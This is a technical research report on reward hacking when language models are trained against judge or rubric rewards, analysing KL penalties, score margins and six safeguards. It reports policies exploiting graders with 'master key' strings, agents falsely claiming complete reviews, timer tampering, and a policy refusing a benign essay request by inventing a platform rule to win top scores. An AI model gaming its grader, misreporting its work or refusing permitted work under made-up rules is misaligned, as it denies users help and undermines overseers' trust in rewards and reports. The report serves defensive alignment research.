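Neither judge scores nor unit tests literally fit the heavy-tailed picture, because heavy-tailed errors must be unbounded, while a pass/fail test returns 0 or 1 and a rubric score can't exceed 1. But unlike a pass/fail test, a rubric can give an exploit a higher score than the policy can get without exploiting the grader. That difference in score can outweigh the KL penalty even if the errors have no tail.

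### What a bound rules out

Kwa and colleagues point out that a reward with a maximum can still act like a heavy-tailed one if it reaches very large values before hitting that maximum. Scores between 0 and 1 can't do this. If honest reports score 0.7, an exploit can score at most 1, which is less than 1.5 times as much.

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that a policy within d nats of the base policy can raise the average of such a score by at most √(d/2). At 0.01 nats, that limit is about 0.07. Under the power law in the earlier worked example, about the same divergence raised the mean by 20.

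Rare errors can have high kurtosis without being heavy-tailed. Suppose a judge wrongly adds 1 to the score of one output in a thousand and grades everything else correctly. The error never exceeds 1, so its distribution has no tail. Yet its excess kurtosis, a common measure of how much extreme values dominate a distribution, is about 995, compared with 0 for a normal distribution and 6 for an exponential one. For any yes/no error with a small probability p, excess kurtosis is close to 1/p, so it rises as the error becomes rarer.

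Kurtosis also describes the error only before training changes it. Wang and colleagues model a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias that depends on the response, and random noise. They define reward hacking as a rise in the average bias during training. A rare, bounded error can still come to dominate training completely, but only if the policy changes a lot.

### Margin matters more than rarity

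How much the policy can change under the KL penalty depends on the scores. The calculation below uses the closed form from the section on KL penalties, in which the best policy multiplies each output's base probability by exp(reward/β).

Suppose the base policy succeeds honestly 20% of the time and produces an exploit once in a million attempts. On a pass/fail test, both score 1, so the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. The ratio stays at 1 exploit to 200,000 honest successes, however weak the penalty is.

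Now suppose a rubric grader gives honest work 0.7 and the exploit 1.0. The odds become (1/200,000) × exp(0.3/β).

| β | Exploits per honest success, both score 1 | Exploits per honest success, 0.7 against 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.000005 | 0.002 |
| 0.02 | 0.000005 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 0.000005 | 53 million |

The exploit becomes more likely than honest work when β falls below the score margin divided by the logarithm of the starting odds, here 0.3/12.2, or about 0.025. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the odds, making the exploit a thousand times rarer lowers this threshold only to 0.016, while halving the margin lowers it to 0.012.

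Developers often use penalties below 0.025. Zhao and colleagues used 0.01 in the run that collapsed into "Thought Process:", and Mahmoud and colleagues used 0.01 with their rubrics. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which trains image models against a judge, sets β at 0.01 for image generation and 0.02 for editing. These values aren't necessarily too low, because the crossing point depends on the margin and the starting odds, but they give little protection against a margin of 0.3.

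A pass/fail reward loses its advantage when the task is hard enough. If the base probability is one in ten million for honest success and still one in a million for the exploit, the policy uses the exploit ten times as often as it succeeds honestly at every β. With β = 0.1, the policy still fails almost every time and exploits the test in about 2% of attempts. With β = 0.05, it exploits the test in 91% of attempts and succeeds honestly in 9%.

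Under this calculation, a judge that answers yes or no falls in the same class as a unit test. The judge may be much easier to fool, but a master key and a correct answer both earn 1, so the policy gains no extra reward from fooling it on problems the policy can solve.

### A policy can't simply choose its correct answers

Zhao and colleagues' judge answered yes or no, yet the exploit took over. The closed form doesn't predict this for questions the policy sometimes got right, because it assumes that training can reach any distribution over outputs. To turn a 20% success rate into 100%, the policy would have to raise the probability of its correct answers alone. It would need to learn to distinguish them from incorrect ones, which is much harder than learning to write the same two words every time.

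*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that training with a binary reward and a small β tends to collapse onto a few outputs. The ideal policy would keep the base policy's full variety of valid outputs, but a real model may be unable to represent that distribution, while it can easily learn one valid output token by token. The prediction is qualitative and concerns the loss of variety rather than exploits. But if a judge accepts a master key on nearly every question, the master key is the easiest valid output to learn.

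We can include this limit in the calculation by giving the policy only two options. It can make an honest attempt, which passes 70% of the time, or use an exploit, which always passes but starts with a probability of one in a million. If the policy can't improve its honest attempts, the exploit scores 0.3 higher on average, even though every individual score is 0 or 1. The exploit overtakes honest attempts at β = 0.3/13.8, or about 0.022, almost the same as with the rubric. If honest attempts pass only 20% of the time, this threshold rises to 0.058.

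So the difference between graded and binary rewards is largest when the policy can learn to succeed reliably. When it can't, its failure rate is the margin by which an exploit can raise its average binary reward. This also fits the results of Lyu and colleagues, whose policies exploited yes/no judges only on problems they usually got wrong.

A KL penalty may still stop a takeover from becoming complete. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with a verifier that makes mistakes. When those mistakes favour wrong answers strongly enough, training without a penalty drives the share of wrong answers to 100%. With any positive penalty, the share settles below that. For a weak penalty, the remaining share of correct answers is roughly

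(β/c) × ln(c/β)

where c is larger when the rewards favour wrong answers more strongly. If β is a hundredth of c, about 4.6% of answers remain correct. A developer would hardly call that protection.

### Errors at the top of the range

In research on rubrics, "tail" can also mean the best-scoring responses. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; appeared at ICLR 2026) argues that a reward mostly needs to be accurate on those responses. Its theory assumes that the quality of the base policy's responses is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and that the proxy scores have the same distribution but may put the responses in the wrong order, so it involves no heavy-tailed error.

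Under these assumptions, the KL divergence of the best policy depends only on β, and its average true quality is

∫ q(u) × exp(u/β) du / ∫ exp(u/β) du, with u running from 0 to 1

where q(u) is the true quality of a response that scores u. The weight exp(u/β) grows exponentially with the score, so mistakes near the top count far more than mistakes near the bottom. The table works out this formula for a correct ranking and for rankings that reverse the order of the best responses.

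| β | KL divergence, nats | Correct ranking | Top 10% reversed | Top half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| 0.001 | 5.9 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Reversing the bottom 10% instead would change these averages by less than 0.0001.

Reversing the top half of the ranking leaves the final policy no better than the untrained one, which averages 0.5. This matches the outcome of catastrophic Goodhart, even though no error exceeds 0.5. However, getting there takes almost 6 nats, and the proxy reward never exceeds 1. How far performance falls depends on how much of the top of the ranking is wrong, although *Chasing the Tail* describes a collapse when the top is wrong. With 10% reversed, quality peaks at about 0.93 and then falls to 0.90.

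Real rubrics also have gaps between possible scores, which the assumption of evenly spread scores leaves out. In the drug-report rubric from the start of this report, the highest score below 1 was 0.8, so an exploit that wrongly earned full marks would beat the best incomplete report by at least 0.2. If scores were evenly spread, there would always be honest responses at 0.99 and 0.999 to compete with it.

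To make rubrics more accurate for high-quality responses, the team showed GPT-4.1 two strong responses and asked it to add criteria that distinguished them. In one medical case, two responses tied until a new criterion required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. The full method repeats this step with the two highest-scoring responses from a varied pool.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using GPT-4.1-mini to check the criteria. On medical prompts, the policy trained with the initial rubrics beat Qwen3-8B, the finished chat version of the same model, 21.7% of the time. Four rounds of refining the rubrics with diverse strong responses raised this to 34.4% and the HealthBench score from 0.300 to 0.351. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, so the HealthBench result is the more independent evidence. In longer runs, policies trained with the initial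 rubrics peaked early and declined quickly. Refinement delayed the decline until late in training but didn't prevent it.

The team also checked how often the rubrics picked the response that GPT-4.1 preferred. The initial rubrics did so for 66.2% of pairs from the weaker base model, but for only 40.3% of pairs from the stronger Qwen3-8B. Refinement with diverse responses raised the Qwen3-8B figure to 47.9%. These figures count ties as mistakes, so a result below 50% doesn't mean that the rubrics usually reversed GPT-4.1's preference. The difference matters for training because a group of tied responses gives GRPO no training signal, while a reversal trains the policy in the wrong direction.

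Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, use "heavy-tailed" in yet another sense. They study how to choose among several finished responses when scores lie between 0 and 1. In their model, the probability that a response scores within u of the maximum is u^(1/κ), and they call the tail heavy when κ is large. At κ = 5, about 63% of responses score above 0.9, while at κ = 0.2, one in 100,000 does. A heavy tail in this sense means that many responses score near the maximum, whereas in the theorems of Kwa and colleagues it means that rare scores are far above the rest. A rubric that most responses nearly satisfy could therefore be heavy-tailed by the *Best-of-Tails* definition but not by that of Kwa and colleagues.

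### Where a heavy tail could come from

A developer can turn bounded judgments into a reward with a much wider range. In agentic training, the most likely way is to add up scores for individual steps. If the judge scores each step between 0 and 1, a 100-step trajectory can receive a reward of up to 100.

In *Stop Summation* (2025), a model trained on summed step scores learned to write only thinking steps, which scored well, and never solved the problem. The paper replaces the sum with the lowest score among the remaining steps, which keeps the range the same as for a single step. A later review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), similarly explains that sums are weak because a few high-scoring steps can make up for wrong ones.

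Summing a judge's per-step scores can produce a gain that outweighs a KL penalty, even when the total isn't heavy-tailed. Suppose an agent stops after each step with probability 0.1, so it takes ten steps on average, and the judge gives every step 0.8. The average total is 8. If the agent lowers its stopping probability to 0.01, it takes 100 steps on average and the average total rises to 80. The KL divergence from the original policy is about 7.1 nats over the whole trajectory, so at β = 0.05 the penalty is only 0.36, compared with a gain of 72 points.

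The length of these trajectories has a light, exponential tail, so catastrophic Goodhart can't occur. But each further step adds 0.8 to the reward and only about 0.1 nats to the KL divergence, so the agent gains by continuing until it reaches a step limit. A KL penalty would have to exceed 7.6 per nat to stop this. The total reward could be heavy-tailed in practice if the base policy sometimes got stuck in very long loops and the judge kept rewarding them, though a step limit would still cap it.

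Errors in the same direction also add up. If the judge overrates each of 100 steps by 0.1 because the agent sounds confident, the total is 10 too high. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be 0.1 too high or too low, the total would typically be off by about 1.

Some recent methods still add up step scores, with good reason. *VeriGate* (2026) credits each step with the scores of the steps that follow it, because a step that looks good may not lead to a solution, while an uncertain one may. The paper warns against combining all the scores into one number for the whole trajectory, since a single biased score could then distort the reward for every step.

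Another possible source is a judge's confidence. A judge can output the probability that a step is correct, and a developer can use the logarithm of that probability as the reward, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does for step-by-step grading. This reward has no lower limit, but it can't exceed 0, so an overconfident judge can't create positive rewards. Because every step adds zero or less to the total, the agent has a reason to take fewer steps.

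Log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), are unbounded in both directions, but they need not be heavy-tailed. A judge that is 99.9% sure gives a score of 6.9, and one that is 99.9999% sure gives 13.8. Under Hsu and colleagues' model of the distribution of q near 1, the probability that the log-odds exceed x is about e^(−x/κ), which is an exponential tail for every finite κ. For a heavy tail, the probability that 1 − q is less than ε would have to shrink more slowly than any positive power of ε as ε approaches 0.

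GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in each group, which amplifies errors when the spread is small but can't create a heavy tail, because the group size limits every advantage (to 7.9 for 64 responses and 32 for 1,024). However, one enormous reward nearly removes the differences between the other responses in its group. If seven responses that don't exploit the grader score between 0.2 and 0.8 and one that does scores 1,000, the best and worst of the seven differ by less than 0.002 after normalisation.

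Normalisation also changes how strong a KL penalty is. If a group's scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, dividing by it turns a margin of 0.3 into 2. If the algorithm leaves the penalty unscaled, the crossing point in the earlier calculation rises from 0.025 to about 0.16. Developers who choose β based on raw rubric scores could then have a penalty almost seven times weaker than intended.

Programs can produce unbounded rewards too, some more naturally than judges do. Suppose the reward is the old running time divided by the new one. Cutting the time from ten seconds to five earns a reward of 2. If an agent tampers with the timer to make it record a microsecond, the reward is ten million. If recorded times near zero are about as common as slightly longer ones, the probability of a reward above x falls only as 1/x, which is a very heavy tail. A rubric grader that scores the same code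 from 0 to 1 couldn't make an error that large.

*T1* (2026) describes a milder risk. It rewards a command-line agent for the number of tests it passes, so the reward can exceed 1. The paper warns that the agent may prolong its work just to pass more tests, and that the number of turns can then grow out of control. It also recommends dividing the count by a fixed number instead of the highest count in the batch, because one extreme result would otherwise rescale every other reward. The range of a reward depends on how the developer constructs it, and its parts can come from judges or programs.

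### What the KL divergence can reveal

Catastrophic Goodhart would show up in training as an enormous rise in the proxy reward while the KL divergence stayed close to zero. In the collapse that Zhao and colleagues observed, the KL divergence surged instead.

We should expect the divergence to surge when a rare exploit takes over under a bounded score. In the worked example with scores of 0.7 and 1.0, the best policy at β = 0.05 is almost always honest and has a divergence of 1.6 nats. At β = 0.02, 94% of its outputs are exploits and the divergence is 12.9 nats. A developer who saw the average reward rise only from 0.7 to nearly 1 while the divergence rose by 11 nats would have good reason to read some outputs.

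A large divergence doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because learning a difficult skill also makes rare outputs common. A policy that learned to solve a problem it initially solved once in ten million attempts would reach a divergence of about 16 nats on that problem.

A policy can also exploit a judge while diverging little from the base policy, and this matters more for agents than the heavy-tailed case does. Smyth and colleagues found that agents explicitly claimed a complete review in about half of the runs where they had missed files. If a judge rewards that claim, training only has to double its probability to make it universal. The resulting divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.035 at β = 0.05. By Pinsker's inequality, this change could raise a score between 0 and 1 by as much as 0.59, so the penalty hardly discourages the exploit.

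Averaging over a long trajectory can also hide a change. Kwa and colleagues define the policy's divergence as an average over the states in a trajectory, which for a language model means an average per token. A three-token exploit that adds 13.8 nats of divergence averages 4.6 nats per token. If one false sentence adds the same 13.8 nats to a trajectory of 10,000 tokens, the average is 0.0014. For agents, developers would learn more from the total divergence, or from the divergence of the final report alone.

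Some training runs have no KL penalty. Lyu and colleagues used none in any of their 46 runs against judges, and the main runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had none either. These are research experiments, so they don't show how common the practice is among large developers. Without a penalty, the fixed odds in the pass/fail calculation no longer apply, because every mixture of top-scoring outputs earns the same expected reward. The course of training then determines which mixture the policy ends up with. Developers can still record the KL divergence without penalising it.

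### How could we measure the tail of judge error?

No published study appears to have measured the tail of a judge's error on agent trajectories. The nearest work, Zhou's *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026), concerns a toxicity classifier and shows how easily such a measurement could go wrong. Zhou scored completions from four open models with Detoxify, which returns a probability between 0 and 1 that a text is toxic, and estimated the *tail index* of each model's scores. An index of zero means an exponential tail, a positive index a power law, and a negative index a hard upper limit.

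When Zhou fitted the top 5% of scores using the raw probabilities, the four estimates lay between 0.9 and 1.2, which would normally mean extremely heavy tails. For one of the models, Mistral-Nemo, fitting the top 1% changed the estimate from 1.2 to −1.0. This happened because the scores cannot exceed 1 and piled up just below it. Texts as different as a violent threat and a sports fan's complaint all scored above 0.995. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, the estimates fell to between −0.18 and 0, which indicates light tails.

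Another apparent difference disappeared with a larger sample. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise its tail index from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fit passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were 0.907 and 0.916. Zhou also found that one pair of models seemed to differ when the analysis used the top 3% of scores, but not at any of the other four cutoffs.

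These results concern how toxic the completions were, not how wrong the classifier was, so they aren't evidence that judge error is light-tailed. They do show how much data a study of judge error would need. In the formula Zhou uses, the standard error of the index is about (1 + index)/√n, where n is the number of scores above the cutoff. *AgentRewardBench* has 1,302 trajectories, so its top 5% contains 65. If the true index were zero, a 95% interval would run from about −0.24 to 0.24, too wide to distinguish an exponential tail from the possible power law that Kwa and colleagues saw in Starling's scores on random tokens. With 10,000 trajectories, the interval would narrow to about ±0.09.

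A useful study would use agent tasks where a program can calculate the true value of each outcome, and would hide that value from the judge. If a second judge estimated the value instead, its mistakes would be included in the measured error. The researchers would record the first judge's score in the form used for training, including any sum over steps, and subtract the true value on the same scale. They would use log-odds only if the policy trained on log-odds, because converting a bounded reward to log-odds gives it a tail that the training reward doesn't have.

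The study would also need trajectories from trained policies, because ten thousand samples from the base policy rarely include anything with a probability much below one in ten thousand (about 9 nats), and training can reach exploits far less likely than that. For each overrated trajectory, the researchers could calculate how improbable the agent's text was under the base policy, excluding tool output. They could then plot the largest error found against improbability in nats. The largest error would grow faster than linearly if the tail were heavy and level off if the score were bounded. The search could miss large errors, so finding none wouldn't prove that none exist.

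Examining correct and incorrect trajectories separately would also help. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) studies a simpler form of optimisation, in which a system generates many responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. It shows that performance can keep improving even when the scores have a heavy tail, as long as correct responses dominate that tail. A heavy-tailed score therefore isn't a warning sign until we know which responses get the extreme values.

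Measuring a tail index would be mostly wasted effort for a rubric score that can't exceed 1. Researchers could use the same trajectories to measure, for each task, how far the best exploit outscores the best honest attempt and how often the base policy produces each. The margin calculation requires these numbers, and the studies of rubric training discussed so far don't report them together.

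## Which safeguards hold when a judge supplies the reward?

The six safeguards in this section reduce or delay exploitation in at least some experiments, but no experiment shows that any of them reliably prevents it. They change the penalty, the judge or the rubric to make the policy produce exploits less often, to make the judge accept them less often, or to reduce how much they outscore honest work. All the experiments graded single answers, so none shows what would happen with agents that take many steps.

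### Penalising steep rewards

A KL penalty discourages every large change to the policy, including good ones. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a penalty aimed more directly at exploits. They argue that exploits often sit on narrow peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change to the policy loses much of the score. Their method, *gradient regularisation*, maximises

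average proxy reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²

The gradient measures how fast the average reward changes with the policy's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, but a narrow peak has steeper sides than a broad one, so the penalty steers training toward broad peaks.

To compute the correction, the algorithm calculates the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, calculates the gradient again on the same answers, and uses the difference between the two. In one set of experiments, this raised the time for each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly mattered because generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

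The theoretical argument assumes that true quality changes smoothly, so if two very similar answers receive very different proxy rewards, the proxy must be wrong about at least one of them. A policy on a broad reward peak rarely produces such pairs. The proof also assumes that actions are continuous with normally distributed noise, which doesn't describe text. And true quality isn't always smooth, since changing one digit can make a mathematical answer wrong.

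The experiments are more convincing than the theory. Ackermann and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the policy learned to add brackets and made-up HTML tags, which raised the judge's score while accuracy fell. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

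| Source of reward | Penalty | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| Judge | None | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| Judge | KL | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Judge | Gradient regularisation | 41.0 | 67.8 |
| Program | None | 52.1 | 72.9 |
| Program | Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 |

Gradient regularisation clearly beat the KL penalty in this setup. For the smaller policy, the average gap over three runs was much larger than the variation between runs. Gradient regularisation also added three or four points when a program supplied the reward, so a little of its benefit probably doesn't come from stopping the policy from fooling a judge. Training on the judge's scores with gradient regularisation still worked less well than training on the program's scores with no penalty.

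This method doesn't change the judge's verdicts or scores, so it can only make the policy produce exploits less often. It could fail if an exploit sits on a broad peak in the reward. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but know of no reward with such a peak. Judges that accept master keys may provide one. Qwen2.5-72B accepted many different openers, so a policy could vary its wording and still earn the reward. Once all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage and the gradient are zero, so the penalty has no effect.

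The same problem makes the gradient norm a less reliable warning. The norm rose in these runs when the policy began to exploit the judge, but it might stay small while a policy moved onto a broad peak.

### Charging more for rare outputs

Zhang and colleagues, whose experiments with stretched rewards came up earlier, still penalise distance from the base policy but measure it with *Rényi divergence*. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio between the two policies. Rényi divergence of order α averages a power of that ratio first and takes the logarithm afterwards:

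Rényi divergence = ln(average of ratio^(α − 1)) / (α − 1)

The formula averages over the trained policy's outputs. As α approaches 1, it approaches KL divergence. At higher values of α, a few outputs with very large ratios dominate the average.

In the earlier example with a threshold of 10,000, the policy makes a thousandth of its outputs 100,000 times more probable, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats. The order-3 divergence squares this ratio to ten billion before averaging, so the average is about ten million and the divergence is 8.1 nats. The table repeats the calculation for the example's other thresholds.

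| Reward threshold | Share of outputs above it | KL divergence, nats | Rényi divergence of order 3, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 8.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00015 | 10.4 |

Rarer and more extreme exploits are cheaper under KL but more expensive under this penalty, which removes the loophole behind catastrophic Goodhart.

The guarantee from Zhang and colleagues covers *sub-Weibull* rewards, whose tails can be heavier than exponential but must be lighter than any power law. For a power-law tail x^(−a), Hölder's inequality shows that the order must exceed a/(a − 1) to limit the average reward. The tail x^(−2) in the table therefore requires an order above 2, and x^(−1.5) requires one above 3. A developer would have to choose the order without knowing the tail.

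The penalty reduced the damage in both experiments. But the extreme rewards came from stretched scores and from attacks on a reward model, so the results don't show that judges produce such rewards in ordinary training.

A Rényi penalty might still help when the score is bounded, but for a different reason. Suppose every honest answer scores 0.7, an exploit scores 1, and the base policy produces the exploit once in a million answers. At β = 0.01, a policy that always uses the exploit gains 0.3 in score and incurs a penalty of about 0.14, whether the penalty is KL or Rényi. Neither penalty is strong enough to make honest answers the best strategy.

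The path to that policy differs between the two penalties. Under KL, making the exploit more common improves the penalised reward almost all the way. Under the order-3 penalty, the penalised reward starts to fall when the exploit reaches a few answers per million, keeps falling until the exploit makes up 5% of answers, and returns to its starting value only at about 42%. Training that moves in small steps might never get past this dip. This assumes the training run can measure the penalty accurately, which is difficult because most of the penalty comes from outputs that a small sample usually misses.

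### Training the judge on empty answers

Zhao and colleagues tried to train judges to accept master keys less often. They started with 160,000 graded answers that other researchers had used to train a judge. They sampled 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence. A typical first sentence says that the solution will find two sets and their intersection. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as wrong answers, added them to the original data, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on the combined set. They call the resulting models master reward models, or *Master-RMs*.

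None of the added sentences matched any of the ten master keys used in the tests. On Multi-subject RLVR, a broad question set, the 7-billion-parameter Master-RM's acceptance rate for every key rounded to 0.0%, but a judge trained on only the original 160,000 answers accepted just 0.1%. The added examples made a clearer difference on NaturalReasoning, as the table shows (acceptance rates in percent).

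| Answer | Qwen2.5-7B, no fine-tuning | 7B, original data only | Master-RM, 7B | Master-RM, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank space | 17.1 | 11.5 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| Comma | 14.9 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| Colon | 23.2 | 11.0 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| "Thought process:" | 20.3 | 10.9 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The training examples were all sentences, but the judge also rejected punctuation, so it learned something more general than a list of banned phrases. It remained accurate on ordinary answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 against human verdicts. The larger Master-RM still accepted the comma more often than the smaller judge trained without the extra examples, so the paper's description of both as "near-zero" is a little generous.

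These rates come from tests on fixed strings. An exploit earns reward in proportion to how often the judge accepts it, so a Master-RM should make these particular exploits spread much more slowly. It may do less against planted verdicts or claims of authority, which look nothing like an unfinished solution. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one known pattern, the policy in some runs exploited another. A developer using this method would need to keep collecting new exploits from the policy and retraining the judge on them.

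### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that reasons before it scores might catch exploits that nobody has listed. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general instructions such as requests for essays and advice. They had a "gold standard" judge, gpt-oss-120b, score about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, then fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these models learned to output a score immediately. Others learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and were then trained with reinforcement learning to predict its scores.

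The team used these judges to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. The table shows each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary responses (Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect) and what happened when policies trained against it.

| Judge | Agreement | gpt-oss-120b's score for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
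| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with a rubric | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning without imitation | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-4B, imitated reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Qwen3-8B, imitated reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement on ordinary responses again did not predict what happened in training. The 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold standard slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter one did, but only the smaller judge produced policies whose gold-standard scores kept rising. For judges without reasoning, a KL penalty did not prevent the decline, and making the judges larger only delayed it.

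Liu and colleagues read the policies' outputs and found that the policies had learned to exploit the gold standard too, so these scores don't show that imitated reasoning is a solution. The scores had risen slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped.

In one case, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, refused and claimed that the platform's rules prohibited writing essays. It then added a line marking the end of the response, praise for the refusal, and an invented rule that banned exactly this request. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, treated the rule as real, concluded that the refusal was correct, and gave it a 9. The policy used the same strategy in all of the more than 100 outputs that the team inspected.

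The judging prompt already contained rules against such tricks, because the team had seen similar ones in earlier runs. Several further changes, including some aimed at this specific strategy, didn't help.

The exploit also worked on other judges. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the policy above DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. On the harder technical prompts, it scored only 39.1%. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% and 86.2% on the two parts, close to OpenAI's o3. That policy invented extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 treated them as the user's. Policies trained from the two Qwen models scored lower on Arena-Hard, so the exploit transferred less well from those base models.

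Liu and colleagues suggest that imitation mattered so much because learning the gold standard's reasoning provides finer guidance than learning its scores. Another explanation fits the outcome at least as well. A judge that copies the gold standard's reasoning may also copy its blind spots, so an exploit that earns an undeserved high score from the judge will earn one from the gold standard too. The judges that didn't imitate the reasoning had weaknesses of their own, and the gold standard could detect exploits of those.

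Reasoning therefore seems to make the judge accept fewer simple exploits, but more elaborate ones remain. It also takes a lot of compute, because the judge has to reason about every response. In these experiments, half of the machines only ran the judge. The results also complicate the comparison of strong and weak rubric judges by Mahmoud and colleagues. Rising scores from a stronger judge can't prove that the policy is improving, so somebody has to read the outputs.

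### Leaving out part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* ignores a random subset of each rubric's criteria at every training step, but always keeps at least three. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are comparable. The judge still grades every criterion in one pass, so the method requires no extra judging.

The method drops criteria at random to keep a policy from relying on any one of them. If an answer leads its group only because it satisfies a single heavily weighted criterion, it loses the whole lead whenever the method drops that criterion. Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on one criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both answers keep an average lead of 2 points, but the first lead has a standard deviation of 2 and the second only 1. Training should therefore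 reinforce the broader improvement more steadily.

By this argument, dropout should do little against a policy that writes vague answers covering many topics, because that policy also leads on many criteria at once. Dropout also doesn't change the average score margin between exploits and honest answers. If it works, it does so by making the policy less likely to settle on a template.

The researchers trained Qwen3 policies on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded the policies' answers on separate benchmarks, which had their own rubrics. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy. The last column shows the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected.

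| Subject and dropout rate | Best score | Average score, steps 400–600 | Disputed credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| Medicine, 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9% |
| Medicine, 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
| Science, none | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| Science, 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8% |
| Science, 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

In science, dropout reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with a dropout rate of 50%. The benefit lasted when the team extended training to two full passes through the data. But stopping the run without dropout at its best point would have given a science score of 67.5, ten points above the average late in training with dropout. A developer who can occasionally grade with a stronger judge may gain more from stopping early than from dropout.

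The medical results are much less certain. A dropout rate of 60% did slightly worse than no dropout, and nearly every setting was run only once. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter policy at 50% dropout, which averaged 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The 3.1-point difference between those two runs is larger than any medical gain for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

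Rubrics often repeat a requirement. If three criteria cover the same requirement, a 50% dropout rate removes all three only 12.5% of the time. *Block Dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, which removes the requirement about half the time. It raised the late average by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across the six combinations of subject and model size. The largest gain was again for the 4-billion-parameter model on medicine, but it disappears if we compare the earlier run of each method instead of the later one.

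### Attacking the rubric before training

Dropout can't supply a missing criterion because it leaves the criteria unchanged. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a method that looks for missing or vague criteria before training starts. One language model writes a deliberately bad answer that satisfies every criterion. If a verifier gives the answer full marks and a separate judge confirms that it has a serious defect, another model revises the rubric to catch that defect. The method accepts the revision only if the bad answer loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

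For example, a rubric for a question about France might check only that the answer names Paris as the capital. An answer that also places Paris in Asia would earn full marks until a revision added a check on the city's location.

Of the six safeguards, RubricArmor acts most directly on the score margin, but it requires only that the bad answer score below 1. The rubrics in one test averaged fewer than five equally weighted criteria. With five criteria, a bad answer that fails only the new criterion earns 0.8 and still outscores an honest answer that misses two and earns 0.6.

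Yang and colleagues first tested whether the rubrics gave the better of two answers a higher score. RubricArmor's rubrics did so 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the method from *Chasing the Tail*. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out a bad answer, probably because some of those defects weren't real and the revisions penalised good answers. The rubrics hardly grew longer during the process, so the gains came from better criteria rather than more of them.

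The researchers then trained three policies with GRPO on 2,000 user queries. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often by a small margin. On a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for response length, the 7-billion-parameter policy trained with RubricArmor had a win rate of 33.6%, compared with 28.9% before training and 32.4% with the best competing rubrics.

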